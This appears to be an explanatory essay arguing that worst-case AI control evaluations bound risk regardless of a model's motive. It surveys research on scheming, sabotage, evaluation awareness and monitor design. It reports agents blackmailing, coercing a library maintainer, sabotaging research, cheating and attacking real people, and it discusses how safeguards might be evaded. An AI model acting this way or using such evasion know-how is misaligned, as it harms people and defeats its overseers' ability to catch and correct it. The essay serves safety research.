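# Why worst-case AI control evaluations do not need realistic motives, and what in them must still be realistic

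## What a control evaluation tests

A control evaluation is a safety test in which people deliberately make an AI model attack the safeguards around it and count how often it gets through. Safeguards are the permissions, monitoring and human review that surround a model in use. *Simulated Control Evaluations* (Olmo, Zhang and Tracy, 2026) defines the test as a measure of whether safeguards prevent bad outcomes even from a model that is "intentionally trying" to cause them. The test normally runs outside the setting where the model does its real work, so people have to infer from the result how well the safeguards would work there, and that inference can be wrong.

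### An agent at work inside a company

An AI agent is a language model with tools. Given a task, such as fixing a fault in a billing program, it reads the files, runs commands, changes the code and checks whether the change works, continuing until it finishes or gets stuck. A person may look at the outcome and very little of what came before. The agent needs access to a company's systems to do this work, and Olmo and colleagues point out that the same access gives it the means to do damage.

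*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind plans to oversee the agents that work inside Google. An agent gains permissions gradually, as its behaviour justifies them. Other AI systems that the company trusts read the agent's reasoning and actions and can block a harmful step before it takes effect. Reviewing the transcript later is enough for low-risk actions that can be undone, but the monitors must be able to block the most serious ones in real time. The company has also built a prototype that reviews completed coding work and sends suspicious cases to people, and has used it to analyse a million tasks.

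Permissions are harder to set for an agent than for an employee. Four Flynn, Google DeepMind's vice president of security and privacy, explains why in Kahn (2026), *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents*. A receptionist and a systems administrator have different rights because they have different jobs, but one agent may do parts of many jobs. Flynn can imagine an agent being allowed to open a database for one task and, minutes later, not being allowed to open it for another. *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), adds two more safeguards: human approval for consequential actions and the ability to shut a deployment down.

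Shah and Flynn found that most of the events that such monitoring flags have no adversarial intent behind them; often the agent has misread the task or been overeager. A company worried only about mistakes could learn a lot from these records. Control evaluations address the worry that an agent might deliberately work against the company, and we can learn much less about that from records of ordinary work.

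### The worry about scheming

Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Researchers disagree about whether AI models already scheme. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues judged that the research up to then could not support strong claims either way, though they took the possibility of scheming seriously.

Shlegeris (2024), in *AI Control*, a talk about Redwood Research's work, explains why it is hard to tell whether a model is scheming. A scheming model would give reassuring answers when questioned. It might ignore a fake opportunity to misbehave in the hope of getting wider access later. In a capability test, which measures what a model can do when it tries, it might sandbag, or deliberately underperform. If people gave it safety research to do, it might return wrong results. Much of the evidence about a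 suspected model therefore comes from the model itself.

In October 2024, Shlegeris guessed that there was a 20% chance of scheming in AIs able to speed up AI research and development tenfold, and a 35% chance in AIs able to make the best human experts obsolete at every task. These are one researcher's hunches, and nobody should rely on the exact figures. But a company that thinks the odds are anywhere near them cannot just assume its AIs will behave well.

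Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* distinguishes two defences. Alignment here means making sure that the models are not scheming. Control means making sure that even a scheming model could not cause a catastrophe, because it cannot get past the safeguards. A company with both defences suffers a catastrophe only if both fail. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on alignment, described the idea to Kahn as a question about what can still limit the harm once alignment, the first line of defence, has failed.

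Security departments have worked this way for a long time. Redwood Research compares the scheming model to a compromised employee. A firm cannot make sure that nobody on its payroll works for someone else, so a careful firm designs its security to hold even if somebody does. Shlegeris gives the example of Google, which considers it unacceptable for any individual employee to be able to read a customer's Gmail, however trustworthy the employee. The comparison is imperfect, because an agent may act much faster and on a far larger scale than one rogue employee, but it is still useful to assume the bad case and ask what would happen next.

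The control evaluation turns that habit into an experiment. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced it in *AI Control* (2023, often cited as 2024) and tried it in a simple programming setting. Redwood's 2024 essay on controlled AIs recommended the method to AI companies generally. At the time, Redwood knew of no other research that explicitly demonstrated a control evaluation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the term and credits Greenblatt and colleagues.

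### From safeguards to counts

In a control evaluation, a blue team designs and runs the safeguards, while a red team of people and models looks for attacks and makes the tested model carry them out. UK AISI describes this as a game, which the blue team wins if even a hostile model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. Some designs add a judge, who in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) hears both sides and decides whether a proposed attack is fair, and whether the harm at issue is serious enough to undermine the case for using the system.

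Developers begin a control evaluation by choosing the specific combination of safeguards to test, including the model's permissions, the monitor, and the rule for when a human checks its work. They also have to say which models they trust. Redwood Research proposes trusting only models too weak to be plausible schemers and treating every stronger model as a possible opponent. A weaker model can then serve as a monitor, while the red team controls the untrusted ones. The choice of trusted models matters a good deal because the red team never controls them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore says that the designers of a test should justify which models they trust and what they allow each team to do.

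A control evaluation also needs a stand-in harm, a harmless event that counts as the catastrophe in the test. The testers cannot let an agent wreck a real system to learn whether it could, so they agree beforehand on a safe event that they can recognise when it happens. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* gives the removal of dummy data as an example. Its author, who had helped write a long technical plan for such a test, was struck by how much judgement this takes. Somebody must decide that the dummy event resembles the real one closely enough, and no experiment fully settles that.

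The red team then produces an attack policy, which is a complete rule for when and how the model attacks and how it behaves otherwise. The policy has to cover honest work because a schemer that wanted to keep its position would do honest work most of the time. In the tests of Olmo and colleagues, the model receives a legitimate main task and a harmful side task, and pursues the side task while doing the main one. A red team can produce this behavior through written instructions or by training the model. Redwood Research describes a red team that first searches for strategies and then tries to train the model to perform the tasks that each strategy requires.

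A control evaluation does not have to be kept secret from the model, which is unusual in AI safety. As Olmo and colleagues observe, the attacker has already been told to attack, so there is nothing to conceal. A propensity test, which looks at what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave, suffers if the model recognises that it is probably being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that it makes test results less trustworthy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real use.

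Once the attack policy is ready, the testers run it many times against the safeguards, usually in a purpose-built environment because an attack on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to measure. They also put work that contains no attack through the same safeguards to see how often the monitoring wrongly flags it.

The last step is to count how the attacks turned out. The red team succeeds if an attack causes the stand-in harm without anyone noticing. Otherwise, the safeguards may catch the attack, or it may fail without setting off an alarm because the model made a mistake or lacked a permission it needed.

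A catch counts as a win for the blue team because it does more than stop one attack. Redwood Research argues that a company that has caught a model red-handed has clear evidence of a serious problem, and is far more likely to shut the model down until it has a credible remedy. Redwood wants a scheming model to cause no catastrophe before somebody catches it, so an alarm that goes off after the catastrophe doesn't count as a win. An attack that fails unnoticed should be counted separately, because it did no harm but also gave no warning, and the company would go on using the model as before.

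Evaluators also use the honest work to measure the false alarm rate, the share of that work the safeguards flag as suspicious. A monitor that flagged everything would catch every attack but bring the company to a halt, so the catches mean little without this rate. Olmo and colleagues therefore report safety at a fixed audit budget, 5% in their main comparison, which limits how much work the monitor may send for closer inspection.

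### An invented example

Suppose that a software company uses a coding agent for 10,000 tasks a day. The company, the agent and all the figures here are invented. The blue team has settled the agent's permissions, set up a monitor and arranged for people to review whatever the monitor flags. The red team has written an attack policy, and both teams have agreed on a stand-in harm. They run 300 attacks in a test environment, with these results:

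| Outcome of the attack | Number | Share of the 300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the stand-in harm uncaught | 3 | 1% |
| Caught by the safeguards | 270 | 90% |
| Failed without being caught | 27 | 9% |

In 297 of 300 cases, the safeguards prevented the stand-in harm or the attack failed by itself. In 30 cases, the 3 successful attacks and 27 of the unsuccessful ones, the company would have had no sign that its agent had turned against it.

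The red team made all 300 runs attacks, so the counts can't be used to estimate how many of the 10,000 ordinary daily tasks, if any, would contain one. Taking 1% of 10,000 therefore doesn't give an expected number of disasters a day. At that daily volume, though, each percentage point in the false alarm rate gives reviewers about 100 honest tasks a day to check.

A sceptic will object that the agent attacked only because a red team told it to, in a situation the testers had made up. Summerfield and colleagues similarly complain that contrived scenarios reveal little about how models behave in the real world. If the sceptic is right, the 300 attacks show that the agent follows instructions, and the company has learned nothing about what it does on an ordinary day when nobody tells it to attack.

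## Deciding whether the test asks what a model would do or what it could do

The sceptic's objection is strong against propensity tests, but the company ran a control evaluation. A made-up reason for misbehaving can undermine a test of what a model would do, but it matters much less in a test of what the model could do. Anyone interpreting a test result should therefore work out which of the two the test measured before worrying about how artificial it was.

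### The objection to contrived scenarios

Summerfield and colleagues at UK AISI rely on this distinction between propensity and capability in their July 2025 critique of scheming research. A model might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing the necessary commands, or it might know the commands but use them only when told to. They would worry most about a model with both the tendency and the ability.

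One of their main examples is Anthropic's blackmail scenario. The testers had a model play an AI assistant pursuing an objective for a company. The model learned from an email that an employee who might get in the way was having an affair with a colleague, and it used the affair for blackmail.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that models can produce harmful and unethical behaviour in such a setting. They doubt that the result is good evidence of how often models would behave this way in the real world, because nobody knows whether the model would have done the same in a less contrived story. According to Anthropic's supplementary materials, the story closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

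They make the same point with desserts. A model that is told to recommend dessert A, and also told that dessert B is better, may waver between the two. Nobody would see that as a threat to humanity. But they argue that many scheming experiments also give the model two conflicting goals, and that readers are alarmed by the story around the goals rather than by the conflict itself.

Their remedy is a control condition, a second version of the test that leaves out the suspected cause. Without that comparison, a tester can't tell scheming from ordinary instruction-following. They also warn against inferring a model's character from a role it plays. We learn very little about what an actor wants or will do offstage from watching them play a convincing gangster.

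### Hubinger's three purposes

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who worked on several of the criticised studies, welcomed the critique and agreed that the research needed more rigour. But he thought that how much a study needs a control condition depends on its purpose.

Hubinger considers experimental controls critical when researchers want to know how likely a model is to misbehave in practice. Anybody can produce any tendency in a model by instructing it to behave that way, so a demonstration without controls provides almost no evidence of propensity. If researchers want to know whether a model can do something, one demonstration can be enough, provided the act is too sophisticated to have happened by luck. Hubinger still thinks controls are important here, because researchers easily overrate the sophistication of what they have seen.

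Researchers may also want to refute a universal claim, such as the claim that a model always follows its developer's rules. One counterexample is enough, however hard it was to find, so controls matter least here.

Hubinger puts the blackmail study in this last group. He objected to the suggestion that Anthropic had "admitted" in an appendix that the scenario was contrived, since the company had openly presented the work as a stress test. Anthropic (2026) similarly describes a later round of simulations, on models from six developers, as an active search for serious misbehaviour under controlled conditions. It also reports that after a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. So agents can use coercion outside the laboratory, though one case is not enough to tell how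 often they do.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The blackmail scenario refutes the claim that the model would never blackmail anybody, but a company can't use it to estimate how often an agent in its offices will do so. Treating the share of test runs that end in blackmail as that rate is the mistake Summerfield and colleagues describe.

A control evaluation tests what a model could do to a particular set of safeguards. It resembles Hubinger's search for a counterexample, because a single successful attack refutes the claim that the safeguards stop everything the model can try. The three successful attacks in the invented company's test refute that claim even though the red team supplied the motive. They do so even if the agent suspected a test all along, because it was attacking under orders. The 297 failures are harder to interpret, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

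### When role-play is a good excuse

Hubinger accepts the comparison with an actor but draws a different conclusion from it. People mostly use a model in the role of a helpful assistant, so what the assistant would do matters a great deal, whatever the underlying model is like.

The explanation that a model was just role-playing should reassure a company only if the model believed the situation was fictional and behaves better when it believes a situation is real. If it does the same thing in both cases, the explanation should not reassure the company, because the role is how the model actually behaves.

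An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 shows how both conditions can fail. During a test of hacking ability, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

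A model that mistakes real people for characters in a test can hurt them while playing a role. The investigators therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. That seems right for a propensity test, though such behaviour is evidence that the problem exists and a poor guide to how common it is.

### How realism changes the measured rate

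*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) gives some idea of how much the staging of a propensity test can change its result. It measured how often Google's Gemini models sabotage their work. An auditor model simulates the user and the computer system, and the Gemini model works inside the simulation as a coding or research agent. All 17 starting scenarios give the agent some incentive for sabotage. In some, a misaligned AI would gain by protecting itself or acquiring power. In others, sabotage would help with a legitimate task in a way the user had not intended. The Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the runs.

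*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post by the Google DeepMind researchers, reports that the rate of misbehaviour rose to as much as 8% when an auditor actively tried to provoke it. In one scenario, Gemini had to summarise a budget spreadsheet containing a recommendation to replace it. Gemini committed sabotage in 6.2% of runs, but in only 0.2% after the researchers removed a single sentence about wiping the model's weights. Critics of the blackmail study had asked for this kind of control condition. More generally, Lindner and colleagues found that sabotage tended to fall close to zero in more realistic environments with fewer nudges.

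The researchers attribute much of the sabotage to Gemini playing along when it recognises a scenario as fiction, and to it sometimes pursuing a goal so hard that it ignores unstated limits. The results still matter, because an agent in real use may well open a spreadsheet about its own replacement. In the discussion below the post, a member of the team argued that a model whose behaviour depends too much on trigger phrases is in effect misaligned, since people will never manage to keep all such phrases away from it.

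OpenAI used real conversations, rather than invented scenarios, to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the newer model's release, the researchers ran the same count on its actual conversations to check the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

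The method was good at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common, but less good at predicting exact rates. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard test made of deliberately difficult prompts. This comparison covers only the categories where both gave a forecast. For GPT-5.4, its predicted rates were on average no more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model. It also underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

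Sampling real conversations can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. A company worried about such failures can't rely on a representative sample of ordinary use and needs a test in which someone orders the model to attack.

Realism does not always make models look better, although the Gemini results might suggest that it does. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) worked with Petri, the open-source auditing tool on which Gram builds. A copy of the tested model criticised several drafts of each of the auditor's moves. The auditor then revised the drafts, and the most realistic one was used. Across up to 149 scenarios, scores for concerning behaviour rose for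 Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5.

Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when the original audits announced the harm openly, but it went along more readily when the harm came up within routine work for somebody who seemed to have the authority to ask. Much of GPT-5.5's bad score in the original audits came from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits no longer created situations that invited them. A contrived propensity test can therefore understate or overstate how often a model misbehaves, so a reader can't correct for it by simply lowering the published rate.

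Even the improved audits were far from realistic. When Sonnet 4.6 had to choose whether an audit or a genuine conversation looked more like real use, it picked the audit in 26% of cases, up from 10% before the improvements. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit about 50% of the time.

### Models that suspect a test

Staging matters partly because of evaluation awareness, which researchers commonly measure in two ways that give very different results. They can search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, which misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. They can also show the model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test, but the question itself suggests that it might have. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat the first measurement as a lower bound and the second as close to an upper bound.

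Williams and colleagues took both measurements with GPT-5.2. When asked directly, the model classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, and 5.38% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it mentioned an evaluation in 1.2–26.8% of alignment test runs, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. The rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones on these measures, which is a good argument for building propensity tests from real use.

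Summerfield and colleagues object that the near-perfect score at sorting transcripts doesn't show that a model knows its own situation, just as a program that separates indoor from outdoor photographs does not know whether its own computer is indoors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) partly addresses this objection by looking inside six models. A simple statistical classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using only the models' internal activity, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models therefore internally distinguish the two kinds of prompt, but this alone doesn't mean they act on the difference.

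In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for sabotage and suspicion together. They had four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. The models had to help with research, such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself, and could have sabotaged that research by doing it badly. An automatic grader flagged a few runs, but human reviewers checked a sample of these and found only false alarms. Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part, and did so openly.

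The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Souly and colleagues distinguish two causes of this suspicion. The environment may look fake, for instance because a simulated program returns implausible output, or the task may be so sensitive that a model would raise the possibility in any environment.

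They had largely fixed the environment. When they ran ordinary coding tasks through their simulator, the best model could tell the results from real work only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios were still recognisable as tests, mostly because the stakes were so high. Suspicion caused by high stakes weakens the inference less if the same tasks would also cause it in real use. The researchers also concede that a model might hold off on sabotage until it was confident of not being caught, and no amount of realism fully removes that worry.

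UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of its runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work. The tests and counting rules differ, so the difference between 17% and 96% does not establish a trend. Still, if a model considers in nearly every run whether it is being tested, its good behaviour in those runs is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

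A model can suspect it is being tested without behaving differently, and published results often don't report whether its behaviour changed. cheema (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found awareness of a test connected to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The effect can go in either direction. According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini usually behaved more safely when it recognised a test, but it sometimes misbehaved because it thought the scenario was a test of deception that it was supposed to pass.

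In principle, the effect is fairly easy to measure. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced cheating from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, cheating fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it covers only one task and one sentence. But if the result holds up, a single cue could make a propensity test underestimate the newer model's cheating by a factor of nearly five.

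### Classifying a published test

The instructions of a test and the number it reports are usually enough to classify it:

1. Collect everything that pushed the model towards some behaviour: its prompt, any special training, the messages of simulated users, and the instructions of any other model that ran the scenario.
2. Decide whether these ordered the misbehaviour, supplied a goal that misbehaviour would serve, or only gave the model work to do.
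3. Find out what the headline percentage counts, and out of what total. A share of ordinary runs in which the model chose to misbehave measures propensity. A share of deliberate attempts that succeeded measures capability. If the attempts had to get past a stated set of safeguards, the test is a control evaluation.
4. If the testers used several sets of instructions, classify the results of each set separately.

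When the instructions given to the model conflict with the paper's stated conclusion, the instructions are the better guide to what the test measures. If the testers told the model to misbehave, how often it did so can't measure its tendency to misbehave, even if the paper's title says it does.

Olmo and colleagues order the model to do a harmful side task and report how well the safeguards hold, so their tests are control evaluations. A reader can ignore whether the model would have thought of the side task by itself.

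The case study by Souly and colleagues is a propensity test because its headline result is how often the research assistants committed sabotage without being ordered to. In most of the scenarios, however, the model that ran the simulation had instructions to get the assistant to sabotage its task without the user noticing. The reviewers confirmed no sabotage despite this pressure, which makes the reassuring result somewhat stronger. If they had confirmed any, readers would have needed to compare it with the scenarios in which the researchers removed the pressure.

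*Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed test in which Gemini models worked on coding tasks in Google's real alignment research code. One task was to review a series of changes. A misaligned model would have had reason to undo one of them, an upgrade to the system that monitors for scheming. With no extra prompting, no Gemini model schemed, which is a propensity result from an unusually realistic setting.

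In other runs, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as securing legal personhood for language models, or encouraged it to be more goal-directed and more aware of its situation. With both kinds of prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed more often than without them on every task. These runs show that the test can detect a scheming model, which makes the clean result without prompting more believable, but they don't measure what Gemini tends to do. Encouragement alone led to scheming with 2 of 10 prompts, and only in that model. A company should take those two prompts seriously if its own prompts contain similar language.

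In some of UK AISI's later tests, the model came upon sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Claude Opus 4.7. Because the model chose whether to continue, these rates measure a propensity, but only in situations where the testers had already set up the sabotage. Nobody can convert the 7% into a rate for ordinary work without knowing how often sabotage would begin there.

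## Why the attacker's motive drops out

A company can run a control evaluation without knowing how often an agent would attempt sabotage without being told to. The agent's reason for attacking matters little to the result, because safeguards respond to what the agent does. If it deletes a customer database, the data are gone whether it wanted to hurt the company or was following a red team's instructions. Writing this argument as a short derivation makes it easier to see where it could fail.

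### The derivation

Let R(a, E, S) be the chance of serious harm when a model follows attack policy a in environment E with safeguards S. The environment consists of the systems, data and tasks the model works with. The safeguards include whatever the company does after an alarm. R covers a fixed amount of use, such as one task or one month, which must be the same in the test and in any claim about real use.

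Two models with the same attack policy send the same commands and submit the same code, whatever their motives, so the monitor and the people who review the work have the same evidence in both cases. If the monitor also reads the model's written reasoning, that reasoning is part of the model's behaviour and belongs to the policy too.

Now take a set of policies, A, and suppose that none of them carries a risk above some small number ε:

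R(a, E, S) ≤ ε for every policy a in A

Suppose also that the real agent might have any of n motives, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ that add up to 1, and that each motive would lead it to follow some policy in A. Its overall risk is the average of the risks of those policies, weighted by the probabilities:

p₁R(a₁, E, S) + p₂R(a₂, E, S) + … + pₙR(aₙ, E, S) ≤ ε

The inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. It holds for every choice of probabilities, so nobody has to estimate them.

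Suppose a coding agent might attack to stop the company from replacing it, to get more computing power, or to damage the company. The agent's policies under these motives carry risks of 0.2%, 0.6% and 1%, respectively.

| Probabilities of the three motives | Calculation | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.14% + 0.12% + 0.10% | 0.36% |
| One third each | (0.2% + 0.6% + 1%) ÷ 3 | 0.6% |
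| 10%, 20%, 70% | 0.02% + 0.12% + 0.70% | 0.84% |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 0% + 0% + 1% | 1% |

Somebody who is sure that the agent wants computing power and somebody who finds the idea absurd can both accept 1% as a ceiling.

The ceiling still holds if a motive nobody has thought of leads to a policy in A, but it may fail if the motive leads to a policy outside A. For example, suppose each of the three known motives has a probability of 30%, and an unknown motive has the remaining 10% and leads to a policy outside A with a risk of 5%. The known motives then contribute 0.54% and the unknown one 0.5%, for a total risk of 1.04%.

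### Which policies belong in A

The set A cannot contain every policy that somebody could write down. For almost any agent with useful permissions, some sequence of commands would get past the safeguards and cause a disaster, so a policy that just issued those commands would have a risk near 100%. The company needs to know whether its own model could come up with them.

In Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Shlegeris explains which conservative assumptions he and his colleagues make and which they don't. They assume that the model consistently tries to subvert the safeguards, knows which ones are in use, plans well and coordinates its copies. The red team may study the kind of work the model will receive and practise against the monitor, but it does not see the particular tasks in the final test, and the model has to produce the harmful actions itself.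 In Redwood's original experiments, some attacks got past every safeguard, and the researchers measured how often this happened instead of concluding that safety was zero.

A therefore consists of the policies that the model could carry out if somebody gave it a good plan. Giving the attacker this advantage cannot make a reassuring result less reliable, because adding policies to A can raise the highest risk in the set but never lower it. Shlegeris likewise argues that safeguards that suffice under the harsh assumptions also suffice if those assumptions are false.

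The generosity becomes a problem when the safeguards fail, since the red team may have succeeded through knowledge or planning ability that the real model lacks. Shlegeris doubts that most of the risk comes from situations where all his assumptions hold. He recalls a study in which finding the best attack rate took heavy computation on GPUs, and he thinks it absurd to suppose that a model could do this internally. He also warns that a company that ranked safeguards only by such tests would undervalue some cheap ones that work well against less capable schemers. A high measured risk is a good reason to investigate but a poor estimate of what the real model would achieve.

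### Separating the chance of an attack from the chance of harm

In his 2024 talk, Shlegeris splits the risk from scheming into two factors:

P(harm and scheming) = P(scheming) × P(harm | scheming)

The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the chance of harm if the model is scheming. Shlegeris writes "doom" where the formula here has "harm", and lets his listeners pick whichever catastrophe they want to avoid. The same split works for attacks:

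P(harm from an attack) = P(attack) × P(harm | attack)

Propensity tests try to estimate P(attack), while a control evaluation sets an upper bound on P(harm | attack). The risk of harm from an attack is the product of the two. Since P(attack) can't exceed 1, the upper bound also applies to the risk. If the bound is 1%, a company that puts the chance of an attack at 20% can conclude that the risk is at most 0.2%, and one that can't estimate that chance can still conclude that the risk is at most 1%.

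Shlegeris's guesses about how many future models will scheme should not be used directly in the formula for attacks, because a schemer might never see an opportunity worth the risk, and a model that is not scheming may do something that amounts to an attack.

Buck Shlegeris prefers to work on P(harm | scheming) because it turns questions about a model's goals into questions about its abilities. Researchers are bad at predicting what goals a model will pick up in training or how it will apply them in new situations. They are much better, though far from perfect, at finding out how well it can do a task, because they can train it on the task and look at the result. In *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024), AXRP podcast host Daniel Filan suggested that control is about whether somebody can break through a wall, while alignment is about how a neural network encodes desires,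 and Shlegeris agreed.

Risk can be easier to measure and still be high. Shlegeris expects control to help substantially with AIs that can replace top human experts, but guesses that it will be useless for AIs sufficiently more powerful than that. For AIs trained with about a million times more effective computing power than the expert-level ones, he put the chance of scheming at 55%. If such a model could defeat every practical safeguard, a good control evaluation would yield a very high risk estimate, and the company would have to rely on alignment.

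### Models that know they are in a test

A commenter on Shlegeris's July 2025 post *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control research* raised evaluation awareness as a further difficulty. The commenter noted that in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, models that mentioned being in a test blackmailed much less. A reply said control evaluations don't have this problem, because in them "it doesn't matter whether the models can tell it's an eval or not".

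The derivation supports the reply. In a propensity test, suspicion can change which policy a model follows, but in a control evaluation the red team has already chosen the policy. Suspicion can then affect R only by making the model carry out that policy less well.

In real use, an agent with its own reasons to attack may hold back because it cannot tell a real opportunity from one the company has staged. Redwood Research counts this doubt among the main difficulties a schemer would face. A control evaluation leaves it out, because the red team orders the attack regardless, and to that extent the test overstates the danger.

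### The comparison with compromised employees

Security against a compromised employee does not depend on the employee's motive either. A bank's rule that two people must approve any large transfer protects against an employee with gambling debts, one with a grudge and one who is being blackmailed. The bank does not know how many of its staff belong in each group, and it would gain little from finding out.

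Redwood Research describes how a careful AI company would plan its security in the same way. The security team first considers how plausible attacks are from people with different resources, including outsiders, contractors, customers and employees. For each plausible group, it then argues that certain properties will hold, such as that the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, never leave the company's servers. The argument must hold even if the attackers use their best available strategy. This requirement has the same effect as using the highest risk in A, because an argument that holds against the best strategy also holds against every worse one, whoever uses it and for whatever reason.

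Cryptographers have made a similar assumption since the nineteenth century. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a code should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system". Shlegeris compares this to assuming that a model knows the safeguards around it, though he thinks a company may have more control over what its models learn than a government has over what foreign spies learn.

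Models differ from human attackers in ways that both help and hurt the defenders. Redwood compares an AI company with Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange whose attackers can fail, switch to a new internet address and try again. A model that the company catches cannot easily start over. But the bank's two-person rule works because the second person is probably honest. If training has given one copy of a model a reason to attack, the other copies probably have it too, so a company would be wrong to treat them as independent colleagues. Overall, Redwood judged the AI company's problem to be harder than Coinbase's.

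### Different motives lead to different attacks

A critic might reply that an agent's motive affects which attacks it tries. An agent that wanted to survive might try to copy itself elsewhere, while one that objected to a research project might return slightly wrong results for months. A red team that gives its model a single artificial goal may never try either attack.

The derivation allows each motive its own policy, so it is compatible with differences of this kind. But these differences limit what a company can conclude from a narrow test. If the red team only tried to delete dummy data, then A contains only attempts at deletion, and the company learns very little about falsified research even from a thousand failed attempts. A reader should therefore compare the harms the red team pursued with the harms the company worries about.

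Many tests specify the harmful task in advance. SHADE-Arena, a collection of such tests that Shlegeris discusses in his post on control settings, pairs each ordinary task with a harmful one. In one test, an agent has to sort receipts and settle debts after a group holiday, and also embezzle money to a particular account. The test gives the harmful task to the model but not to the safeguards. Shlegeris thinks it is reasonable for an attacker to know of opportunities that the defenders have missed, but artificial to tell the model its harmful task each time. He would rather have the model think of attacks itself.

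Telling the model which harm to cause raises the measured risk, because the model doesn't have to find a target itself. It can also lower the measured risk, because the model has to pursue the assigned target, while an agent with its own goals could choose an easier one if one were available. A company can't assume that these effects cancel out, so testing several kinds of harm is much more informative than testing one many times.

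No red team can try every attack, and a model may need only one that works. *On requiring very good capability evaluations*, an online discussion, gives two answers. First, the red team needs only a large and representative sample of the best strategies, because missing the bad ones does not matter. Second, the model risks being caught if it does not know which strategy works. If the safeguards stop all but one of N strategies, such a model has an (N − 1)/N chance of picking one that fails. With 20 strategies, the safeguards would catch it 95% of the time.

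The sampling answer fits the derivation well. The answer about N strategies depends on the model not knowing which strategy is open, so a company should be careful with it. The policy "use the open strategy" has a risk of 100%, so if the model could find out which strategy is open, that policy belongs in A and the ceiling is worthless. Redwood normally assumes that the model knows the safeguards, and under that assumption a company can't rely on most of the protection that the model's ignorance would provide.

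### Harm without scheming

A model may also do serious harm without any hidden plan. It can obey a malicious instruction in a document, carry a flaw that somebody planted through its training data, or misread its situation, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked real people.

The derivation does not depend on scheming, so it covers all these models if the policies they follow are in A. Accidents should be in A because a capable attacker can do on purpose whatever the agent might do by mistake, and can make it look like a mistake. But if the red team concentrated on hiding what the model was doing, it may not have tried unconcealed blunders that reviewers would approve as routine.

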